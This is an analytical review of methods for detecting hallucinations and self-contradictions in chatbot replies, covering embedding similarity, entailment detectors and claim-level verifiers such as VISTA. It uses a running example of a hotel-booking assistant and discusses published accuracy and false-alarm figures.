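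The experiments used only seven prompts, too few to establish how often the method works. But the result for the nonsensical prompt suggests that if the Lisbon assistant answered "7 to 10" to every paraphrase of the breakfast question, the score would be low, because the replies would be stable and relevant. Even if the assistant alternated between 7 and 8, the embeddings would barely differ.

### "The Semantic Illusion"

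The most direct measurement of these weaknesses comes from Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*. The study compares replies with retrieved documents instead of the user's question, but it uses the same kind of similarity. It combines three scores, each of which should be higher for a hallucinated reply:

- **Document distance** is 1 minus the highest cosine between the reply and any of the documents.
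- **Lack of entailment** depends on the least supported sentence in the reply. An entailment model estimates the probability that each document implies each sentence. The score takes the best document for each sentence, finds the sentence with the lowest probability and subtracts that probability from 1.
- **Unmatched words** is the share of the reply's content words (strictly, tokens) whose similarity to every word in the documents is below 0.3.

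The final score is the average of the three. To choose a threshold, Sinha used conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting error limits from examples with known labels. The method sorts the scores of replies known to be hallucinated and places the threshold about 5% of the way up from the bottom. With 595 examples, that is the 30th lowest score. The detector flags any new reply that scores at or above the threshold and should catch about 95% of hallucinations, provided that they resemble the examples. The method controls only recall, so the detector will also flag any sound replies with similar scores.

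Sinha applied the procedure to four datasets:

| Dataset | Source of the hallucinations | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 96% | 0% |
| HaluEval | Wrong answers written by ChatGPT on request | 95% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Errors in ordinary output from several models | 95% | 88% |
| WikiBio | Errors in biographies written by GPT-3 | 97% | 50% |

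Swapped answers were easy to catch. Their average score was 0.49, compared with 0.11 for sound answers, and the two groups did not overlap. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.33 for hallucinated replies and 0.30 for sound ones. The threshold that caught 95% of the hallucinated replies also flagged every sound one, so the detector was slightly less accurate than a coin toss. With the recall target lowered to 80%, the false alarm rate was still 90%.

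A larger embedding model from OpenAI didn't help, again flagging every sound reply. A combination of two entailment models did better, with 93% recall and a 57% false alarm rate. Sinha also gave the document and the reply to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and asked whether the reply was faithful. This judge model flagged only 7% of sound replies (11% according to an appendix), but it also caught only 67% of hallucinations. Sinha estimated that the embedding-based detector would have a false alarm rate of about 78% at that recall. The judge was clearly better, but not good enough to rely on alone.

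A reply can match a document closely without answering the question, and neither the documents nor the question contain the user's earlier corrections. The study's figures therefore don't show how often similarity to earlier turns would catch an outdated date, but they make it seem unlikely that the same scores would pick out a single wrong value.

The wrong answers in HaluEval, the dataset with the worst result, came from asking ChatGPT for plausible ones, although Sinha describes them as real hallucinations. Such answers may be unusually close to the correct ones, which would exaggerate the difficulty of detection. Marín also warns that text written under such an instruction carries traces of it, which a detector may learn to spot instead of the errors. RAGTruth is better evidence about errors that arise in normal use, and the false alarm rate on it is still very poor, at 88% (95% confidence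 interval 77% to 95%, based on 65 sound replies).

The WikiBio result is much less certain. About 92% of the 238 biographies contain hallucinations, which leaves at most about 19 without hallucinations for estimating the false alarm rate. The detector's accuracy was 91.6%, about the same as flagging every biography would have achieved.

In Sinha's study, hallucinated replies had higher average scores than sound ones on both datasets, at 0.162 against 0.066 on WikiBio and 0.332 against 0.302 on HaluEval. These averages contradict Sinha's claim that the direction reverses between the datasets, with hallucinated replies scoring higher on WikiBio and lower on HaluEval.

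Sinha also argues that embeddings will become less useful as models improve, because better models make more plausible errors. That may be true, but the comparison between GPT-3's biographies and ChatGPT's deliberately wrong answers is weak evidence for it, because the two datasets differ in task and in how the errors arose, as well as in the model. On RAGTruth, the false alarm rate was nearly the same for OpenAI's models (89%), Mistral (88%) and the Llama-2 family (86%).

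Comparing the reply with the question as well as the document may recover some of the lost signal. Marín divides the angle between reply and question by the angle between reply and document. A ratio below 1 means the reply is closer to the question than to the document. On 10,000 HaluEval examples, the ratio averaged 1.18 for sound replies and 0.91 for hallucinated ones, and its AUC averaged 0.805 across five embedding models. Traces of ChatGPT's instructions may account for part of that success. Still, the result suggests that closeness to the question can be a warning sign when a reply should draw on another source.

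### Similarity to a correct answer

A question is a poor standard for judging an answer because it doesn't contain the answer. Two studies from 2026 suggest that embeddings wouldn't do better even if the checker had a correct answer to compare with the reply.

Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models what they knew about thousands of people, tools and other subjects. Their measure, NameRank, is the share of models that recognise a subject. A judge model compared each reply with a reference text and counted it as recognition only if it contained a specific, correct fact not revealed in the question. Excluding refusals, the average cosine similarity between reply and reference text was 0.88 for the 84,518 replies that showed recognition and 0.80 for the 43,831 that did not.

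Those averages differ, but the two groups overlapped so heavily that no threshold could separate them. A fabricated biography of a computer scientist can be close to the reference if it describes the right field. Some replies in the second group were not hallucinated and contained only safe generalities. But the judge and the embeddings disagreed most clearly on confident, wholly invented biographies of little-known researchers with common names. Li and Shi say an embedding score would have accepted these.

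Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, obtained an even worse result. They had Llama-2-7B answer questions about short passages, some of which did not contain the answer. Another model, Mistral-7B, labelled the replies as hallucinated or sound. On 5,000 test replies, the AUC was 0.411 for cosine similarity and 0.422 for a measure of shared words.

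An AUC below 0.5 means that the ranking was wrong more often than right. Reversing it would raise the AUC from 0.411 to 0.589, which is still poor. The unanswerable questions may partly explain this result. The right response to them is that the passage doesn't contain the answer, so there is no correct answer for the response to resemble. The labels also came from Mistral, a fairly weak model, so some of the apparent errors may be labeling mistakes.

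The same study trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect hallucinations from Llama's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing a reply. The best probe had an AUC of 0.858, so the activations contained information about hallucinations that similarity between texts didn't capture. Companies that use a closed model through an online service usually can't see its activations, so they can't use such a probe.

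### Where a relevance score helps

A relevance score is good for catching replies on the wrong subject. Sinha's swapped answers resemble a software fault that sends one user the reply to another user's question, and a similarity score should catch most such mix-ups with very little computation. It may also catch an assistant that keeps discussing Lisbon after the user has asked about parking in Porto. Reply (1) is harder to catch than either because its subject is close to the right one.

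A low relevance score is a reason to look at the reply again, but it doesn't prove the reply is faulty. If the user asks about breakfast and the assistant adds that the hotel will be closed on 14 May, the extra information lowers the score even though the user needs it. A sensible request for clarification may also score poorly.

The relevance score should be used alongside the other checks, including those for contradictions, and a high score doesn't justify skipping them. Sinha suggests using embeddings as a first filter and sending only the flagged replies to a more expensive judge model. At the threshold set for HaluEval, that filter would have sent the judge every sound reply and 95% of the hallucinated ones, saving almost no work. A less sensitive filter would save more, but in the Lisbon conversation it would send the judge reply (1) and let through the wrong date, the steps and the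 wrong hour. Embedding the whole dialogue can help reveal drift over several turns, but a single changed digit would affect an embedding of that much text even less.

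## Testing the reply for contradictions with earlier statements

Reply (3), "7 to 10, but the entrance has steps", passes a relevance check because it answers the question and stays on the subject of the hotel. To catch the contradiction, a checker has to compare the remark about steps with the assistant's earlier statement that the entrance was step-free. The usual tool for this is an entailment model.

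### From conversations to sentence pairs

Researchers had entailment models for pairs of sentences before they applied them to chatbots. In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) applied these models to conversation by assuming that every contradiction lies in some pair of sentences. In one of their examples, a chatbot answers "i'm a lawyer" to one question about its job and "i'm a doctor" to the next. They deliberately left out contradictions that take more than two sentences to express.

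The Dialogue NLI training set has 310,110 sentence pairs, built from conversations in which crowdworkers played characters, each with a short list of facts such as "I have a pet dog". Annotators reduced each fact to a triple, here (i, have_pet, dog), and software matched lines of conversation to the triples. Two sentences with the same triple became an entailment pair. Contradictions came from swapping part of a triple, for example "like" for "dislike", "short" for "tall" or three sisters for four. Neutral pairs combined unrelated facts, such as owning a car and owning a pet.

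The best model trained on these pairs labelled 92% of a human-checked test set correctly. A model trained on sentences from image captions labelled only 47% correctly, so an entailment model that works on one kind of text may fail on conversation.

Chatbots of the time often chose a reply by ranking a list of candidates, and Welleck and colleagues used their model to re-rank that list. They compared each candidate with every fact about the chatbot's character and moved it down the list according to its highest contradiction score. The share of top-ranked replies that contradicted the character fell from 32.5% to 9.0% on facts about possessions and family, from 17.6% to 4.1% on likes, and from 8.0% to 5.7% on personal attributes. These tests favoured the method because they used the same kind of triples as the training data. In live conversations, human judges marked 23% of replies as contradictory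 without the re-ranking and 19% with it (25% and 16% after adjusting for strict and lenient judges).

### Reading the whole dialogue or one pair at a time

The re-ranking experiments compared replies with a character description. In *I like fish, especially dolphins*, Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) compared them with earlier turns instead. They showed crowdworkers part of an existing conversation between two people and asked them to add one or two messages, so that the last one contradicted something its speaker had said before. The crowdworkers also marked the earlier messages involved in the contradiction. Each person could write at most 20 examples, which limited repeated patterns.

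The resulting dataset, DECODE, contains 17,713 contradictory dialogues. Three more people confirmed the contradiction in 4,121 of them, and the researchers kept these for development and testing. They added an equal number of ordinary dialogues as examples without contradictions.

They then trained two kinds of detector, both based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. One reads the entire dialogue history as a single text and compares it with the last message. The other pairs the last message with each earlier message by the same speaker and keeps the highest score:

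score = max { f(uᵢ, uₙ) : uᵢ is an earlier message by the speaker of uₙ }

Here uₙ is the last message and f is the model's estimate of the probability that the two messages contradict each other. The detector flags the last message if the score exceeds 0.5. The highest-scoring pair also shows which earlier message caused the flag, which helps reviewers.

| Test dialogues | Accuracy, whole dialogue | Accuracy, pairs |
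|---|---|---|
| Written by crowdworkers, like the training data | 96.9% | 93.2% |
| Real chats between people and chatbots | 70.0% | 84.7% |
| Crowdworkers' dialogues with the contradicted messages removed | 34.4% | 78.4% |

The whole-dialogue detector looked better until it was tested on unfamiliar conversations. The last row suggests why. With the contradicted messages removed, the final message has nothing left to contradict, yet this detector still flagged about two-thirds of the dialogues. It had apparently learned to recognize the way crowdworkers write contradictions, regardless of what came before.

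Half of the dialogues in the first two tests contained a contradiction, far more than in ordinary use. Nie and colleagues also ran the pair detector on every chatbot message in the original chats, where only 381 messages were contradictory. Recall was 74% but precision was 24%, which means about 900 of the detector's roughly 1,180 flags were on messages that weren't contradictory.

They also tried re-ranking with a chatbot called BlenderBot. The share of replies judged contradictory fell from 29.0% to 1.1% according to the detector, but only from 31.8% to 25.6% according to human judges. Most of the apparent improvement must have come from selecting replies whose contradictions the detector missed, so a developer who uses a detector to choose replies needs another way to measure the outcome.

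A detector that pairs only messages by the same speaker misses replies that contradict the other speaker. In the Lisbon conversation, it would compare "the entrance has steps" with the assistant's recommendation, but not "your arrival on 12 May" with the correction to 14 May, because the user wrote the correction. Later test sets cover more sources of contradiction. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes one, CI-ToD, that checks replies against the user's query, the dialogue history and a knowledge base.

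### Contradictions written by chatbots

A detector trained on contradictions that people wrote on request may not recognise those that chatbots produce by accident. Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*. They collected 10,503 contradictory replies from eight chatbots by giving them conversations that ended with a follow-up question about something the chatbot's side had said one to five messages earlier.

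A detector trained on DECODE correctly classified 95.2% of human-written examples but only 54.0% to 65.5% of the chatbots' replies, where guessing would have scored 50%. Training on replies from the other chatbots raised accuracy on the chatbots' replies to between 69.0% and 80.0%.

The chatbots' contradictions differed from human-written ones in at least two ways. Some occurred within a single message. For example, one model said it had visited a place, then added that the place was in a country it had never been to. For seven of the eight chatbots, at least 4 of 50 sampled contradictions were like this, compared with none of 200 written by people. Others were ambiguous. One speaker reports a promising interview, then explains that it went well because "they called me back to set up an interview". This is a contradiction only if both mentions refer to the same interview. When one annotator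 saw a contradiction, the other two agreed 78% of the time for human-written messages but only 30% of the time for chatbot replies. Some of the detectors' apparent errors may therefore be defensible readings.

### Explaining and repairing a contradiction

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues*, wanted a model to detect, explain and fix contradictions. They had ChatGPT write 6,130 short contradictory dialogues, each with an explanation of the conflict, and added ordinary dialogues from two public collections for a total of 12,387. They trained small open models on most of this data.

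Training raised detection accuracy from 63.8% to 97.4% for Mistral-7B and from 33.6% to 95.2% for LLaMA2-7B. These figures probably overstate the models' ability to detect contradictions, because ChatGPT wrote all the contradictory dialogues and none of the consistent ones, so a model could have scored well by recognising ChatGPT's style. The models' explanations are more informative, because a model can't explain a conflict it hasn't located. In an automatic comparison with the reference explanations, 32% of LLaMA2-7B's explanations passed before training and 87% passed after.

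To repair the contradictions, the researchers asked a model to rewrite the dialogue. About 49% of the test dialogues contained a contradiction at the start. After the trained LLaMA2-7B rewrote them, 5.1% still did without an explanation and 3.9% with one. The researchers used one of the trained detectors to count contradictions, so the true figures may be higher, as they were for BlenderBot.

One of their two repair strategies changes the later statement to fit the earlier one. In the Lisbon case, it would change "the entrance has steps" to "the entrance is step-free". This would make the conversation consistent, but if the entrance does have steps, it would delete the only warning the wheelchair user received.

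### What has replaced the early detectors

Dialogue NLI and the DECODE detectors are now mainly of historical interest, because a strong general-purpose language model prompted to look for contradictions does better without special training. *Dialogue You Can Trust* (2024) reported that GPT-4o was already about as accurate as people at spotting self-contradictions in a set of 108 dialogues.

*VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on 500 of the dialogues collected by Sato and colleagues, half of them contradictory. GPT-5, reading the whole dialogue, caught 87% of the contradictions, and 92% of the replies it flagged were contradictory, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 8% of the consistent replies. Its accuracy was 89%, compared with at most 80% for the detectors trained on such replies, though the samples were not identical. Small models still did poorly.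 Llama 3.1 8B caught 94% of contradictions, but only because it flagged nearly every reply.

Even GPT-5's recall dropped to 15% when it judged extracted claims without the dialogue. Lewis and colleagues give the example of two claims, that the assistant's brother lives out of town and that the assistant's brother lives in the city. The assistant might have two brothers, so the claims don't clearly conflict until the checker learns from the conversation that there is only one.

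Small entailment models are still used as filters that need little compute. For dialogue, *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) recommends combining one with a similarity score, although the entailment model missed plausible errors such as the wrong director for a film.

### How false alarms add up

Pairwise checking has a statistical problem that a better classifier reduces but doesn't remove. Suppose an entailment model wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of sound pairs, and its errors are independent. If the checker flags a reply whenever any pair looks contradictory, the chance of flagging a sound reply after n comparisons is

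1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

| Claims in the reply | Earlier statements per claim | Pairs | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 33% |
| 4 | 40 | 160 | 80% |

A conversation can easily contain 40 statements and an ordinary reply four claims. With that many to compare, the checker flags most sound replies.

False alarms sharply reduce precision because real contradictions are uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies contain one and the checker catches 45 of them. With a false alarm rate of 33%, it also flags about 314 of the 950 sound replies, so only one flag in eight is correct. With a rate of 80%, about one in eighteen is correct. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) makes the same objection to pairwise checks, which become impractical as the set of statements grows.

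Treating the errors as independent is a simplification, because the 160 pairs reuse the same four claims, and a model that misreads one claim may misread it in many pairs. Such errors cluster in fewer replies, which lowers the overall rate. With 40 pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from 1%, if all the errors fell on the same replies, to 40%, if no reply had more than one.

The assumed false-alarm rate of 1% is realistic for a tuned model on related text. *FACTTRACK* (2024) looked for conflicts between facts in story outlines, where an estimated 3% of 856,748 pairs were contradictory. With a threshold meant to flag about 3% of pairs, the entailment model had 60% precision and 60% recall. If those figures hold across all the pairs, the model wrongly flagged about 1.2% of the pairs that were not contradictory.

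The rate may be much higher on unrelated text. The right label for two sentences about different things is usually "neutral", but *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that an entailment model often reported contradictions between a claim and sentences from irrelevant Wikipedia pages. Most pairs of sentences in a long conversation are also unrelated. For example, a remark about the hotel's entrance has nothing to do with most of what the user and the assistant have discussed.

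### Reducing the false alarms

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to set a stricter threshold. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5% over 160 independent pairs, the model could wrongly flag only one in about 3,100 consistent pairs. At a threshold that strict, it would probably miss many real contradictions.

Setting the threshold for whole replies is better. The developer runs the checker on several hundred replies known to be sound, records the highest score for each, and sets the threshold so that only 5% of these scores exceed it. This method doesn't assume that the scores within a reply are independent. However, the sample must contain conversations as long as those in real use, because a longer conversation gives the checker more chances to produce a high score.

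The other approach is to compare fewer pairs. If a search finds the three earlier statements most relevant to each of four claims, the checker compares 12 pairs instead of 160, and the chance of a false alarm falls from 80% to 11%. The benefit may be larger, since the search removes unrelated pairs that entailment models misclassify. But the checker can't catch a contradiction with any statement the search misses.

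A recent system for policy documents shows how to do this well. In *CLASH*, As Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for conflicting rules in a local government's staff policies, which contained 1,755 clauses and therefore about 1.5 million pairs. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model adds a sentence of context to each clause, because "The supervisor shall approve all requests" might concern leave, overtime or purchasing.
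2. The model also writes an imaginary clause that would contradict the real one. The search ranks other clauses by their similarity to both. For "the entrance has steps", it would also look for text resembling "the entrance is step-free".
3. A small, cheap model screens the results and keeps any pair that might conflict. This left 490 pairs.
4. A stronger model judges each remaining pair with the five clauses before and after each half.

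The researchers had planted 100 contradictions. With GPT-5.1 in the last step, the system found 76 and raised 5 false alarms. Without the surrounding clauses, it found 81 but raised 29 false alarms, often because a neighbouring clause contained an exception that resolved the apparent conflict. With a small entailment model in the last step instead, the system found 62 and raised 41 false alarms. In another test, As Sami and colleagues asked two other language models to list every contradiction in a whole document. Recall was above 90%, but precision was below 14%.

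The exact figures won't carry over to chatbots, because people write policies more carefully than they chat, and planted contradictions may be easier to find than natural ones. But the same two steps should still work, with a broad search to find the few pairs worth checking and a strong model to read each pair in context.

Another safeguard is to test each surviving pair in both orders. If A contradicts B, then B contradicts A, but a language model's verdict can depend on the order. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), about a tenth of the contradiction verdicts on pairs of mathematical sentences changed when the researchers swapped the order. A checker that requires the same verdict both ways will raise fewer false alarms but miss some real contradictions.

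Checking the whole text at once instead of comparing pairs of statements doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-4o wrongly flagged 28% to 30% of consistent documents when asked whether an entire document contradicted itself. GPT-5's rate on chatbot dialogues was much lower, at 8%, but that test only covered conflicts with a statement at most five messages back.

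### Contradictions that no single pair contains

Suppose the Lisbon assistant mentions that the hotel's lift is out of order until 20 May, and later tells the user to take the lift on arrival. Those two statements are compatible, since a guest might arrive in June. Each is also compatible with the user's arrival date of 14 May. The conflict appears only when all three are checked together, which a pairwise checker doesn't do. *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (2024) gives a simpler example: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies.

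Arithmetic often causes the same difficulty. If the user wants three nights and the assistant has quoted €120 a night, a total of €480 is wrong, but any two of these figures are consistent: €480 would be right for four nights at €120, or for three nights at €160. Given the right values, ordinary code can check that the total equals the nights multiplied by the rate. *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs* (2026) treats booking dialogues as sets of values that must satisfy certain rules. With human-annotated values and rules covering the whole dialogue, the method was 91.6% accurate. Applying the rules only locally reduced this to 79%, and having GPT-4o extract the values gave 75.9%, mainly because of extraction errors.

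A simpler rule handles direct conflicts between numbers. *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) converts each statement into a triple and reports a contradiction when two triples about the same thing have similar relations but different numbers. This should catch an assistant that says breakfast starts at 8 and later says 7, a difference that barely changes the embeddings. But the rule doesn't do arithmetic, so it might also flag "two adults and two children" as contradicting an earlier "four people".

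Other contradictions are only implied. If the assistant has described the entrance as step-free and later promises that staff will carry the wheelchair up from the street, it has not mentioned steps, but the promise makes little sense without them. An entailment model may well return "neutral". *RankJudge* (2026) plants conflicts of this sort to test judge models, for example by changing "primary factor" to "one of several factors" in different wording. A checker can try to catch them with a looser definition of contradiction, as Welleck and colleagues did when they counted looking forward to a basketball game as contradicting a dislike of sporting events. That definition can also flag consistent statements, because someone who dislikes sport may still enjoy one game with friends.

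A reply can also contradict an earlier statement without being wrong, because users change their minds and a reply that follows the new instruction will contradict the old one. Shil and Samui describe a user who gives a coffee brand the slogan "Fueling your day" and then asks to change it to "Relax and unwind". Their system sets the replaced slogan aside before making any comparisons. This revision is easy to recognise because the request contains the word "change". A revision is harder to recognise when the user only mentions the new detail, as in "we land on the 14th".

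Assistants also need to be able to correct themselves. "I was wrong about the entrance: it has steps" contradicts the earlier recommendation, but the wheelchair user needs to know it. A pairwise detector would flag this correction, and a system that re-ranked replies by contradiction score would rank a reply that repeated the mistake above it. When the assistant openly corrects itself, the checker should look for evidence of the new value, such as a tool result, instead of treating the change as an error. Reply (3) mentions the steps without acknowledging any change, so the checker should still flag it.

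## Checking each claim against a running record

An entailment model that compares a reply with earlier messages keeps no results from one turn to the next, so it gives a statement from the hotel's website no more weight than one the assistant made up. A checker with a running record keeps results by splitting each reply into claims, testing each claim, and storing some of them for later turns.

VISTA (Verification In Sequential Turn-based Assessment), by Lewis and colleagues, checks each claim against a running record. They designed it for chatbots that retrieve a document before each reply, and it uses this document as the reference text.

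### How VISTA works

The method prompts a language model several times for each reply:

1. The model reads the dialogue history and lists every claim in the assistant's latest message.
2. It takes the claims one at a time and decides whether the reference text or the stored claims support them. If so, the claim is "verified".
3. It sorts each remaining claim into one of four categories: contradicted, lacking evidence, out-of-scope or abstention.
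4. Ordinary code adds the verified and out-of-scope claims to the store and leaves out the rest.

In step 1, the model must also list presuppositions, which are things a speaker takes for granted without stating. Someone who writes "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" implies that it is one, so this becomes a separate claim. "Hello Marie, welcome to COSI" yields the claims that the user's name is Marie and that the speakers are at COSI, a museum. The model uses the conversation history to replace words such as "it" with names.

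The categories in step 3 separate problems that many other methods treat alike. A contradicted claim conflicts with the evidence, as when the assistant describes an outdoor science park as indoor. A claim lacks evidence if it is factual but the evidence neither confirms nor refutes it. Out-of-scope claims are opinions, recommendations and personal experiences, such as having a favourite painter. In an abstention, the assistant says it doesn't know or refuses to answer, which may be the right response. The store includes out-of-scope claims because an assistant can also contradict its own opinions.

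### One reply, six claims

Suppose the Lisbon assistant has retrieved a page from the hotel's website. The page mentions a step-free entrance and a breakfast room on the ground floor, but no breakfast hours. The store already contains the claim from turn 2 that the entrance is step-free. The assistant replies: "From your arrival on 12 May, you can have breakfast from 7 to 10 in the lovely room on the ground floor, but the entrance has steps. I don't know if there are vegan options."

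Applying the definitions by hand gives these labels:

| Claim | Evidence available to the verifier | Label | Stored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The breakfast room is on the ground floor | The hotel's page agrees | Verified | Yes |
| The breakfast room is lovely | None needed for an opinion | Out-of-scope | Yes |
| Breakfast runs from 7 to 10 | None | Lacking evidence | No |
| The entrance has steps | The page and the store both have "step-free" | Contradicted | No |
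| The user arrives on 12 May | None | Lacking evidence | No |
| The assistant doesn't know if there are vegan options | None | Abstention | No |

The verifier labels the date as lacking evidence, but the correct label is contradicted, because the user moved the arrival to 14 May. By default, the verifier reads only the reference text and the stored claims, which come only from the assistant's messages. It would also find no evidence for the correct date, unless the assistant had repeated it and the model had stored it. Giving the verifier the dialogue history would solve this problem.

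### Results on four datasets

Lewis and colleagues tested VISTA with eight models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5, on four sets of conversations with reference texts. They compared it with a plain judge model and with FActScore, an older method that also splits text into claims but checks each one against a fixed document without using the conversation. The table shows the average accuracy across the eight models.

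| Dataset | Labelled replies | VISTA | FActScore | Plain judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | 500 | 62% | 56% | 53% |
| BEGIN | 500 | 80% | 61% | 66% |
| FaithDial | 2,229 | 75% | 58% | 55% |
| FADE | 639 | 64% | 56% | 55% |

VISTA was more accurate than FActScore in all 32 combinations of model and dataset, and more accurate than the judge in 30. Both exceptions were with Llama 3.1 70B. Some of the smaller differences, such as GPT-5's on AIS, could be due to chance.

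The comparison may be unfair to the judge. These datasets generally count anything the document doesn't support as a hallucination, so Lewis and colleagues had VISTA flag a reply if any claim had a label other than "verified". The remark about the lovely breakfast room would be enough to get a reply flagged. But the judge prompt in their paper covers only unsupported factual claims, so a judge that followed it wouldn't flag opinions.

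VISTA's prompts also contained worked examples, and the judge's did not. On FaithDial with the model DeepSeek-V3, removing the examples reduced VISTA's accuracy from 81.7% to 70.2%. This was still well above the judge's 55.5%, so the examples account for only part of the difference.

The running record did not improve that result, since accuracy was 81.70% with the stored claims and 81.74% without them. Removing the dialogue history from the extraction step lowered accuracy to 77.2%. The reference text was evidently enough to check most claims once the model had written them out in full.

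The store was occasionally essential for confirming a claim. In one conversation, the assistant compared Elvis Presley, "the king of rock and roll", with Michael Jackson. The retrieved document covered only Jackson, so the verifier could confirm the claim about Presley only because it was in the store from an earlier turn. Such cases are rare in these datasets but may be more common in long conversations.

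### Adding the dialogue to find contradictions

Stored claims alone are a poor basis for detecting contradictions. With only these claims, GPT-5 had a recall of 15% on the chatbot dialogues from Sato and colleagues, so Lewis and colleagues added the full dialogue history to steps 2 and 3. The table gives the F1 on the same 500 dialogues.

| Model | VISTA by default | With history | With history but no stored claims | Plain judge |
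|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9% | 86.1% | 85.1% | 89.1% |
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 82.0% | 76.2% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.6% | 74.6% | 69.9% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6% | 72.7% | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 42.7% | 19.1% | 67.0% |

The history improved results for every model, by far the most for GPT-5. With the history, VISTA had a higher F1 than the plain judge for three of the five models. Llama's high score as a judge is misleading because it flagged nearly every reply.

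The stored claims helped the weaker models much more than GPT-5. Lewis and colleagues suggest that a ready-made list of earlier claims helps models that have difficulty finding those claims in the conversation. GPT-5 did best when it simply read the dialogue once and judged the reply, which is also much cheaper. For contradictions, at least, a strong model seems to gain little from the extra steps.

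The rule for what to store probably explains part of the poor default result. These dialogues have no reference documents, so an ordinary factual claim usually lacks evidence and isn't stored. In the Lisbon conversation, if the assistant said that breakfast runs from 7 to 10 and later said 8 to 10, VISTA wouldn't have stored the first claim and so couldn't detect the conflict by default. It would be better to store such claims with a label that lets the verifier check later replies for conflicts with them but not use them as support.

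### What human annotators found

Lewis and colleagues also had three linguistics students label 227 replies from 140 conversations. DeepSeek-V3 made a first list of claims for each reply, which the students could edit, add to or cut before choosing labels. They settled disagreements by majority vote or discussion, and the final set contained 888 claims:

| Label | Claims |
|---|---|
| Verifiable | 418 |
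| Out-of-scope | 227 |
| Lacking evidence | 213 |
| Abstention | 22 |
| Contradicted | 8 |

The students' labels agreed closely before the discussion, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.832 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The figure covers only claims that matched between annotators, so it doesn't reflect disagreements about which claims a reply contained.

The students confirmed only eight contradicted claims, even though the researchers had deliberately included 20 conversations in which VISTA, running on DeepSeek-V3, had reported a contradiction. Eight claims can come from at most eight conversations, so the students confirmed no contradiction in at least 12 of the 20. False alarms were also common with GPT-5, which labelled 28 claims as contradicted when only 6 were. It missed 2 of the 8 real contradictions, but eight cases are too few for a reliable estimate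 of recall.

The students' verdict differed from the original dataset's for 60 of the 227 replies (26.4%). In 52 of these, the dataset had marked the reply as supported, but the students found something unverifiable in it. They found an unsupported or contradicted fact in 34 of those replies, and an opinion or expression of uncertainty in the other 18. Working through a list of claims may have made the students more thorough, though Lewis and colleagues note that different instructions could also explain the difference.

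Most of the other eight differences arose because the original annotators had apparently judged the reply without the conversation. One reply credited "the EDM-pop duo" with a breakthrough song. The annotators marked it as unverifiable, but an earlier message made clear that the duo was the Chainsmokers.

VISTA agreed with the students' labels on 92.5% of replies with either GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3. That is only 9.2 percentage points better than flagging every reply, which would have scored 83.3% because 189 of the 227 replies contained something unverifiable. With Llama 3.1 70B, VISTA scored 79.7%, worse than flagging every reply.

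Flagging every reply that contains an unverified claim would be too broad. It would flag five out of six of those 189 replies, many of them only because they included an opinion or an admission of ignorance. The claim labels allow a more selective policy, such as flagging contradicted claims immediately and looking up the ones that lack evidence.

### A stricter rule about sources

VISTA lets an assistant's earlier claims support its later ones, but the checker in *TEA-Bench* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does not. The benchmark tests emotional-support chatbots that can look up information with 31 tools, including maps, weather reports and news. After each reply, a judge model receives the whole conversation, including the tool results, but checks only that reply.

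The judge first looks for concrete details, such as named places, times, events and weather conditions. It accepts a detail only if the user stated it earlier or a tool returned it. An earlier statement by the assistant doesn't count. If any detail fails this test, the reply contains a hallucination, and the judge describes the most serious one.

In the Lisbon conversation, "the entrance has steps" would fail because it came from neither the user nor a tool. The earlier claim that the entrance was step-free would also have failed unless a tool result supported it, so the checker could have flagged the problem two messages earlier. The claims "7 to 10" and "8 to 10" would both fail, but a result from the hotel's booking system would show which was right.

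This prompt may miss the outdated date, because the user did mention 12 May in turn 1 and the prompt has no rule about statements the user later corrected. A capable judge model might notice the correction in turn 3, but the rule as written accepts either date.

Sui and colleagues exempt emotional support from the check, along with general suggestions such as keeping a journal or listening to music. A remark like "that sounds exhausting" can't be traced to a source, and flagging it would serve no purpose. The judge also accepts suggestions the user didn't ask for, vague references such as "a nearby park" if a tool has found one, and reasonable elaborations such as describing that park as quiet.

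The exemption for elaborations would be risky in other settings. If a tool describes the Lisbon hotel as accessible, a judge might accept "the bathroom has grab rails" as a reasonable elaboration, and a wheelchair user could book the hotel because of it.

To test the checker, Sui and colleagues had three people label 50 replies each. The checker's precision was 89%, and Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.70. The annotators worked from the same written rules as the judge model, so the test shows that the model applied the rules much as people would, but not that the rules are right.

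The benchmark's main result is that, for all nine chatbots tested, access to tools lowered the share of factual replies that contained a hallucination. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share fell from 65% to 21%. Some of this improvement comes from how the benchmark defines a hallucination. Without tools, only the user's own statements can support a detail, so even a correct remark about the weather counts as a hallucination.

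### The cost of splitting replies into claims

VISTA's prompts handle one claim at a time. For a reply with N claims, of which U are not verified, it needs

model calls = 1 + N + U

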